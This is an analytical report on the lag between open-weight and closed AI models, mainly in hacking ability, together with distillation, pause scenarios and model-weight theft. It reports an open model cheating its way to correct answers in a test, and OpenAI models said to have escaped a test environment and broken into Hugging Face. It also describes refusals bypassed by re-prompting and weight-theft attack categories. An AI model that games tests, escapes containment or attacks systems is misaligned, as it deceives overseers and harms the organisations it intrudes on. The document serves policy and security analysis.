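General benchmarks are a poor guide to how long defenders have before a specific dangerous ability spreads. Hacking is the best-studied case. In July 2026, AISI published tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April. AISI had considered each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The first set of tests had 70 narrow tasks covering skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption, and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each.

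GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches on its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task.

The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. A model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself, so one failed step can block the rest. In a range called The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps through a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

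On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even at release. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they lost track of a long plan. AISI treated the longer lag on ranges as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

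AISI's overall estimate was a lag of four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, had found a lag of six to ten months. The gap in hacking therefore seems to have narrowed, while the gap on general benchmarks had grown since early 2025.

The open models were also much cheaper to run, at their developers' advertised prices:

| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
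|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens | $1.19 | $46 | $85 | $85 |
| One narrow task, V4-Pro against Opus 4.5 | $0.28 | – | $12.50 | – |
| One narrow task, GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.6 | – | $6.12 | – | $15.17 |

The figures for narrow tasks cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so real costs may differ. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro. The extra runs are an advantage against many weakly defended targets, or on tasks where a fresh attempt might succeed, but they are less useful if every run stalls at the same step.

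Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks, mainly those that involved figuring out how a program worked, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its study probably underestimated them slightly. But The Last Ones had no defenders watching the network, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies should be harder to attack. The comparison included no closed models released after February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

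### Later tests of open models

Early results suggest that a model can be close to the frontier overall and still be far behind at hacking. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's general measure. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of building a complete attack from a known flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

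Zhipu then trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work by letting it practise in controlled environments. In August, the company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Axios noted that this was higher than the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggested no lag at all. But in October, an outside comparison by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model but scored only as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The comparison used an Epoch AI index that covers only hacking.

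Another evaluation, by the security company Irregular, gives a reason to be careful with single scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks but, in a separate test, broke its instructions and reached correct answers by cheating. An examiner who checks only the answers would count the cheated ones as successes.

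By December, an open model had made the jump that AISI was unsure about. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Moonshot model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. The lag was about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

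One of the ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and weak login methods disabled. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Neither model finished the hardest range, Zero Energy. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but ran Kimi as released, and Kimi never refused.

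Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Faisal gives the cost as about $42 per successful run. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker with Kimi's success rate would spend about $140 for each network breached. The basic defences still had some value, because the model failed in seven of the ten attempts.

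### What defenders did with the time

If a lag of four to seven months holds, hacking abilities that closed models first showed in December 2026 will reach public weights between April and July 2027. Whether that is enough preparation time depends on how quickly defenders can use it. For a flaw that already exists in some software, they stay ahead only if:

time to find it + time to fix it + time to install the fix < lag

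The best test so far is Project Glasswing, the limited release of Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April 2026. Anthropic describes the model as the first that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and Anthropic expected others to gain the same ability.

Some defenders moved quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to the model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It is unclear from that count how many of the bugs an attacker could have used, but it suggests that a skilled team with a frontier model can clear a large backlog within weeks. Other defenders probably moved quickly too. In July, Stewart reported that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities spiked after Mythos appeared, and Epoch AI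 took the spike as a sign that AI was finding flaws on a large scale.

According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 ended that head start within five months. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and those techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Epoch AI's index also leaves it unclear whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. Counting back six to seven months from the October comparison gives a date around Mythos Preview's debut, but counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives a date in the winter, before that debut.

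During its two-week delay, Zhipu gave selected security partners controlled access, a much shorter version of what Anthropic had done.

Finding and fixing flaws now takes less time than getting the fixes onto people's machines. The programmer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI can find and repair flaws faster than people can, which leaves deploying the fixes as the hard part. A hospital, for example, may have to test an update on old equipment, or may find that the supplier no longer makes updates.

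Even Mozilla takes time to deliver a fix after publishing it, a delay that security specialists call the patch gap. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that Anthropic's public models could also build some when their safeguards were off. By October, an open-weight model could do this kind of work reliably. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 build attacks, for about $1,000 each, that worked on six Firefox releases. Once a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords.

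This result limits how much any lag can help defenders. A few months' notice lets them fix old flaws, but every new fix starts another race between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and users installing the patch, and attackers now have a capable model to help them. Finding more flaws makes the problem worse for a while, because each published fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. To win these races, software makers have to shorten the patch gap to days or hours. A longer lag would give them time to arrange this, but they would still have to do it.

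Four to seven months is therefore probably enough for a large software maker that finds its own flaws and controls its own updates. It is too short for many organisations that depend on others for fixes and install them slowly, including some of the hospitals and utilities that worry governments most. They would benefit more from simpler measures that don't require them to know about each flaw in advance, such as the protections in Doing Life.

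### When defenders need open weights

The delay also affects defenders if the best closed models refuse to help them. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset, and the intruder stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models it hosts.

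Investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading closed models, but this meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left Hugging Face's systems.

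At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model the attacker had used and thought it could have been either a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one. The Next Web has since called the incident "OpenAI's breach", so the attack shouldn't count as an example of criminals misusing open weights. It is better evidence about defence, where a model several months behind the frontier was more useful than stronger models that refused to help.

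Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and passed its complaints to the providers. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they could run themselves and have it ready before an attack. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving vetted investigators access with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Investigators would still have to get that access before an emergency, and might not want to send stolen passwords to another company.

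Hugging Face's advice is harder for smaller organisations to follow. An organisation with a single consumer graphics card would have to rely on a model up to a year behind the frontier, while a well-funded attacker could rent a server and use a model only a few months behind.

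## What would happen to the gap if the leading developers slowed down

The lag figures come from years in which the leading companies improved their models as fast as they could. A follower that stays four months behind might be improving almost as fast as the leaders on its own, or it might be slow and keep up by copying them, and the lag would be the same in both cases. If the leaders stopped, a follower that improves on its own would soon overtake them, while one that relies on copying would have less and less to copy and might barely catch up.

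### A simple model of the gap

A small model shows how much depends on this difference. It is an illustration with assumed values, not a forecast. The unit of progress is one month at the leaders' present pace, so the leaders advance by 1 each month. Followers would advance by a each month without any help. Copying adds k times the gap, D, because followers have more to copy when they are further behind. Each month, the gap therefore changes by:

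1 − a − kD

The gap is steady when this equals zero:

D = (1 − a) ÷ k

If the leaders stop, the 1 drops out and the gap starts to close. Followers draw level after this many months, where ln is the natural logarithm:

D ÷ (1 − a) × ln(1 ÷ a)

After that, they have nothing left to copy and continue at pace a. The table starts from a four-month gap, Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026. The last column is in months of progress at the leaders' old pace.

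| Followers' own pace (a) | Copying rate (k) | Months to draw level | Followers' lead a year after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.225 | 10.2 | 0.2 |

The followers catch up within a year in every row, even when they are slow on their own. Their progress after that varies much more. When a is 0.8, they are half a year ahead of the old frontier by the end of the first year, but when a is 0.1, they have hardly moved past it. Scher and colleagues' estimate that an American pause might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up corresponds to a value of about 0.4 for a.

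If the leaders only slow down, followers overtake them only when the leaders' pace falls below a. If a is 0.25 and the leaders halve their pace, the gap shrinks from 4 months of progress at the leaders' original pace to about 1.3, and then stays there. The calendar lag would be about 2.7 months, because the leaders now take twice as long to make the same progress. A slowdown can therefore remove most of the difference in ability while published lags fall by only a third.

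In reality, leaders advance in jumps, and the value of a would change if followers gained or lost chips. But the model separates how much followers gain by copying from how fast they could advance alone, whereas the lag figures combine the two.

### Copying the leaders' answers

The most direct evidence of copying comes from the companies whose models others have distilled. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access and hide the traffic among ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers,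 and to grade answers against a set of criteria so that Claude could serve as the judge in DeepSeek's training. KVIA reported that OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that month in a memo to a House committee.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. At least one follower, then, was watching the leaders' releases and drawing on new ones almost immediately.

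The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen model, and used Claude to help build its training environments and research new model designs. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, then kept the answers as training data.

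Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's commerce ministry said American officials' distillation charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, the German broadcaster DW reported.

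Anthropic can count the requests it receives, and it says it traced many of them through technical records, in some cases to particular researchers. It can't measure as directly how much the answers improved another company's model. Anthropic also supports chip export controls, and the accusations help it explain why Chinese models have improved despite them. DW reports that Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credits much of the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

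The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how easily people can overstate the role of distillation. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot had developed the model by distilling Claude Fable 5. But Fable had been on general sale for less than three weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. SemiAnalysis counts 114 days from mid-February to Fable's release, which puts the release around 9 June, days before the shutdown, and Fable returned only two weeks before Kimi K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers for the last stages of training, but most of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters must have come earlier. Other Claude models may have contributed to that work.

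### What copying is worth

Anson Ho's estimate that distillation saves severalfold compute, but probably not tenfold, rests on a few rough comparisons. In one, DeepSeek used its R1 model to train Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Without distillation, reaching the same results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, would have taken several times more compute. On a mathematics test, it would have taken at least hundreds of times more. Ho distrusts figures that vary so much between tests, and looked for cases in which a model kept a broad range of abilities.

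Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the method, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's effect in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. None of these comparisons measures compute directly, and Epoch AI presents the overall estimate as a weak guess.

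The amount of data is unlikely to be the obstacle. DeepSeek's experiment used about 4 billion tokens. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens if a typical exchange contains 10,000, a figure Ho takes from Lambert. Lambert thought even 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

But a distilled model's performance depends on its own size as well as its teacher. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work. To reason well in many settings, a model usually also needs reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. A follower has to build those tasks and pay for the training, though Alibaba apparently used Claude to help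 build its tasks. These limits fit the gap model's assumption that copying brings a follower closer to the leaders but cannot put it ahead of them.

Followers can also copy ideas without access to anybody's model. They can read papers, hire researchers, or work out a method once they know that it is possible. Academics imitated DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 with roughly half the compute, and their model scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for the original. Ho has also heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement, though Anthropic had far more compute than most followers.

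SemiAnalysis measured how long open models took to catch up with the first closed model of each new kind. On its combined score for reasoning, DeepSeek's first R1 fell short of OpenAI's o1, but a revised R1 caught up in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. SemiAnalysis says the time halves with each generation of models, though the last drop was a little less than half. Followers may have become better at copying or faster at developing models on their own, and these timings are consistent with either explanation.

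Followers also copy one another. Lambert wrote in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that many Chinese companies had come close to the best open models in only six months, and that some of them had started after DeepSeek's success. A halt by American companies would not stop this copying, so the weaker followers would keep catching up with the strongest one.

### Whether the leaders can stop the copying

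Anthropic has built systems to look for telltale patterns, such as thousands of similar prompts arriving from coordinated accounts. It shares what it finds with other companies and checks some types of customer more strictly. It also hides Claude's full reasoning and instead returns a coded reference that its own system can look up later.

The copiers adapted to each of these measures. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in new sessions. Another company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool.

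eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a 10 June letter to two senators in which Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If the September total is comparable, at least 122 million more took place between then and the end of July, or over 2 million a day. Some of the increase may be older traffic that Anthropic found later. Even so, the countermeasures hadn't stopped the copying by midsummer.

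*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) explains why distillation is hard to stop. Chinese students, programmers and companies buy access to American models through a grey market, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Its operators create accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. They can also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers, so distillation data is a by-product of a business that would exist without it. Uren expects the market to adjust to anything short of an outright ban.

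By November, however, there was some evidence that safeguards against distillation were slowing followers. Zhipu missed its planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, partly because these safeguards had become more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The explanation comes from one unnamed person, and Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Earlier that month, Moonshot, another target of the countermeasures, had published a model about two months behind the frontier. If safeguards have started to slow followers, the effect is too recent to show up in the lag.

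In the illustrative model, countermeasures that halved the copying rate would eventually double the steady gap, from four months to eight. If the leaders then stopped advancing, followers would still catch up, but later than they would have without the countermeasures.

### How fast followers could go alone

Compute gives a first indication of a. A leader's compute becomes about twelve times as productive each year, on the earlier figures of fourfold growth in computing power and threefold gains from better algorithms. A follower whose compute also grew fourfold, but who discovered nothing new, would have an a of:

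log 4 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.56

A follower with no new chips that found half of the algorithmic improvements on its own would manage only about 0.22. These calculations are crude, because much algorithmic progress comes from experiments that need chips, but they suggest that a follower's own pace depends heavily on whether its supply of computing power keeps growing.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and unnamed people told The Business Times that it expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and probably used them in Thailand. The American rule that took effect on 19 November is aimed at this kind of arrangement, and requires licences for large amounts of computing power from advanced chips in foreign data centres. The same rule could delay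 Zhipu's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

If each major release represents a similar step forward, doubling the interval would halve Moonshot's pace. That pace would still include gains from copying, so its unaided pace without overseas chips would be below 0.5. The company might instead save up larger improvements for each release, and it has an obvious reason to call the rule harmful. Its claim is also only a forecast about a complete cut-off, which has not happened. But the forecast fits the rough calculation and suggests that governments could lower a as well as k. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as facing pressure on both at once.

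Followers also develop new techniques. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models three or four times its size. However, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, although the leaders never paused for long in those years.

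The leading developers came closest to a pause after GPT-4. SemiAnalysis observes that from March 2023 until the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's new general models were mostly cheaper and faster, not smarter. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. That is a gain of 3 to 4 points a year, compared with about 12 in the year to April 2026. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, however.

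In December 2024, followers nearly caught up on SemiAnalysis' scale, where DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind the closed models, the widest gap it records. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in ability can correspond to many months when the leaders are hardly improving.

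An open model took 21 months from GPT-4's release to get that close, and by then OpenAI had started on reasoning models. This suggests that followers moved much more slowly than the leaders normally did, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if the leaders halted today, because open developers began that period much further behind and one of the strongest, Meta, had plenty of chips.

Better AI could also change a. Ho points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which may widen the gap in the next few years. If the leaders stopped training, followers could still use those same models for as long as the leaders kept selling them. A company like Alibaba could keep using Claude to help design the training of its own next models.

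On this evidence, a value of *a* between 0.2 and 0.6 seems reasonable for a well-funded Chinese company that can still get chips, with the lower half more likely if the new controls hold. For a criminal group, *a* is close to zero, and the group would gain from a halt mainly through weights that others kept publishing.

### Limits on release and limits on training

The model so far covers a halt to training in which the leaders' existing models stay on sale, so followers can keep copying until they catch up. If the leaders also withdrew those models, and followers could no longer copy their ideas either, catching up from four months behind would take 4 ÷ a months. That is 8 months instead of 5.5 when a is 0.5, and 40 months instead of about 10 when a is 0.1. But every customer would lose access to the withdrawn models. Uren makes this point about the American export controls of June, which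 would probably have stopped distillation "only because they effectively prevented everyone from using the models."

Halting training would not immediately freeze the public frontier either, because developers can release models months after training them. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. For Fable, the gap was 114 days, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. If a law banned new training but let companies release models they had already trained, the public frontier might keep moving for several months, giving followers more to copy.

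A limit on release has nearly the opposite effect, because the leaders' private models keep improving while outsiders have no way to distil them. If new releases were banned and a = 0.5, then after a year followers would be about 3 months ahead of the last released model and would appear to the public to be in the lead. But if the leaders had kept improving their private models at the old pace, they would be 12 months ahead of that release, and their real lead would have grown from 4 months to almost 9.

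There is some evidence that withholding a model protects it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers, while companies repeatedly targeted its generally available models. Anthropic might have missed an attempt, though, and the proxy services that copiers use often rely on keys stolen from legitimate businesses, so a copier could reach a restricted model with a trusted customer's key. Researchers who change jobs would also take ideas with them.

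However, the leaders might not keep up their old pace, because they pay for much of their computing power with money from customers and from investors who expect future sales. A short delay before each release would do little damage to that business. But a ban on releases lasting a year or more could slow training, in which case the private lead would grow less than the calculation implies.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

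The brief shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an accidental test of a limit on release. It was far too short for anyone to train a large new model in response, but it can still show whether an open-weight model became the best one available while the strongest closed models were unavailable.

By 17 June, five days into the shutdown, no open-weight model had overtaken the withdrawn Fable 5. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, while Fable 5 scored 60. GLM-5.2 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older. The order did not cover OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5, released in April, or Anthropic's Opus models, which remained good enough for Zhipu to copy. Anthropic says Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days in June to extract reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8.

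The result might have been different a month later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*), 34 days after the shutdown began and 15 days after Fable returned. Moonshot claimed the model outperformed every rival except Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 (Quartz, 2026). The government had restricted both of those models in June.

If both restrictions had lasted into the second half of July, Kimi K3 would have become the best model on general sale by Moonshot's own ranking, though not at hacking, where its test results were weak. Anyone could have downloaded it from 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI would still have had better models, but they could have offered them only to government-approved customers.

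## Stolen and leaked weights

A thief who steals a leading developer's model weights has an equally capable model immediately and pays nothing for training, while a company that distils or imitates leading models takes months to get closer to them. A criminal group could not afford to train a frontier model, so it can only get a closed one by stealing the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, gives the standard account of this risk. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could therefore have generated about 16 trillion tokens for the cost of the training. Besides the weights, the thief would need only hardware and the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

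### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at weights. They sorted these into nine kinds:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
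- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping
- getting physical access to equipment
- compromising a supplier
- recruiting, bribing or extorting people

The listed attack methods range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against an AI company.

RAND also divided attackers into five classes by their money, skills and staff. Each security level is the protection a developer needs against the matching class.

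| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy victims, for example with ransomware |
| SL3 | Well-resourced criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most state operations, including those of a top state with more urgent targets |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority for them |

The experts rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They judged eight methods practical for states but not for criminals or insiders. They mostly agreed about criminals but differed widely about states. They generally agreed that insiders are a major risk to developers.

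Each rating is for a single operation, so the danger grows with the number of attempts. If one attempt had a 5% chance of success, for example, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeded would be:

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. Transferring a file the size of Kimi K3, 1.4 terabytes, over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about three hours. If a developer capped outgoing traffic from its weight servers at a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 13 days, giving the developer much longer to notice it. The cap would not stop an insider from copying the weights to a portable drive.

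### Where the laboratories stand

Developers do not publish their security levels, so the available estimates are informed guesses. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3 in February 2024. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while perhaps a few were starting on SL4 and some were still much lower. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people working to give American laboratories the option of SL5 by 2028.

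Neither estimate comes from an audit, and the more recent one is a year and a half old. If they are roughly right, a capable criminal group had a realistic chance of stealing model weights in 2025. Ladish's example of such a group is Lapsus$, a loose band of hackers that stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022 and got into Nvidia by deceiving people. States can do considerably more. Chinese hackers took plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors first, even though the US government had a strong incentive to protect them.

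Money is a large part of the problem. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and he cites RAND's view that some of the necessary research could take five years. A company that paid for all this alone would fall behind its competitors, so he expects commercial incentives to get most companies to SL3 and a few to SL4. Thiergart suggests rewarding better security with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. A licensing law could instead require the same security level from every developer, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for paying for it. Regulation could therefore reduce the number of unlicensed models that come from stolen or leaked weights.

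RAND classes attackers partly by how many skilled people they employ, so better AI makes those classes less stable. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its own models had carried out the July attack on Hugging Face after escaping a test environment. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) says that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could do this. If a small gang can replace some skilled people with AI agents, defences that would have stopped it in 2024 may no longer be enough.

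RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) offers a partial answer. It describes SL5 facilities that would only run finished models. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. Mathematical proofs would check the most sensitive components. RAND says developers could build such sites now with proven technology and recommends them for national security and emergency services.

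The sites would have limited connections to the outside, fixed software and few people allowed in, so they would suit a government agency much better than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. They would also protect a model only after it arrives, so a thief could still steal the weights from the company that trained it, where researchers need to work with them every day. Thiergart said in 2025 that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines.

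### Stealing methods

Stolen weights can bring a thief level with a developer, but they contain only part of what the developer knows about building the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this knowledge, meaning the training techniques and design ideas that make models better or cheaper. It identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge and defines five matching levels of protection.

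An idea is much harder to guard than a file of several terabytes, because it may be only a few lines of code, and copies of it exist in documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who worked on it. Experts who took part in the study thought getting insights from people was highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Employees also sometimes reveal ideas without any attacker involved, by saying too much at a conference or a party.

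The main defence is compartmentalisation, letting each person know only what the job requires. The lower levels consist of ordinary good practice, plus programmes to detect disloyal insiders. The top two may require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. These measures slow research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so a company may reasonably protect its methods less strictly than its weights.

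Stolen methods could still be worth more to a rival developer than stolen weights. Given the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, a developer whose methods were a year out of date could cut its compute needs to a third by stealing current ones. In the earlier formula for a follower's lag, that saves:

log 3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.44 years, or about five months

The benefit of better training methods lasts through later models too, until the methods become outdated. But only those who can train large models can use them, so a gang without a data centre would gain little.

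### What has leaked

The best-known leaks of weights happened between 2022 and 2024.

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sold access to an image generator specialising in anime. Its model soon spread as a torrent, a file that users pass directly between their computers. Hobbyists ran it at home and blended it with other versions of Stable Diffusion, the open model on which NovelAI had built its own. The leaked model became a common starting point for these hobbyists, but NovelAI kept its paying customers and later released better models.

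Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Programmers quickly got the smaller versions running on laptops, and many people built on them without Meta's permission. That July, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and developers moved to the lawful model.

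In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. The leaked model was popular with hobbyists for a while. In February, Mistral launched a stronger model through its own service.

RAND wrote in 2024 that there was "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and cited reports on LLaMA and Mistral. None of the leaked models displaced its developer's later work, and people who wanted a better model had to wait for a developer to train one.

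LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked after their developers had given the weights to outsiders. Weights that a developer never shares are harder to steal, so these leaks are weak evidence of how often thieves will succeed against such a developer.

### Intrusions in 2026

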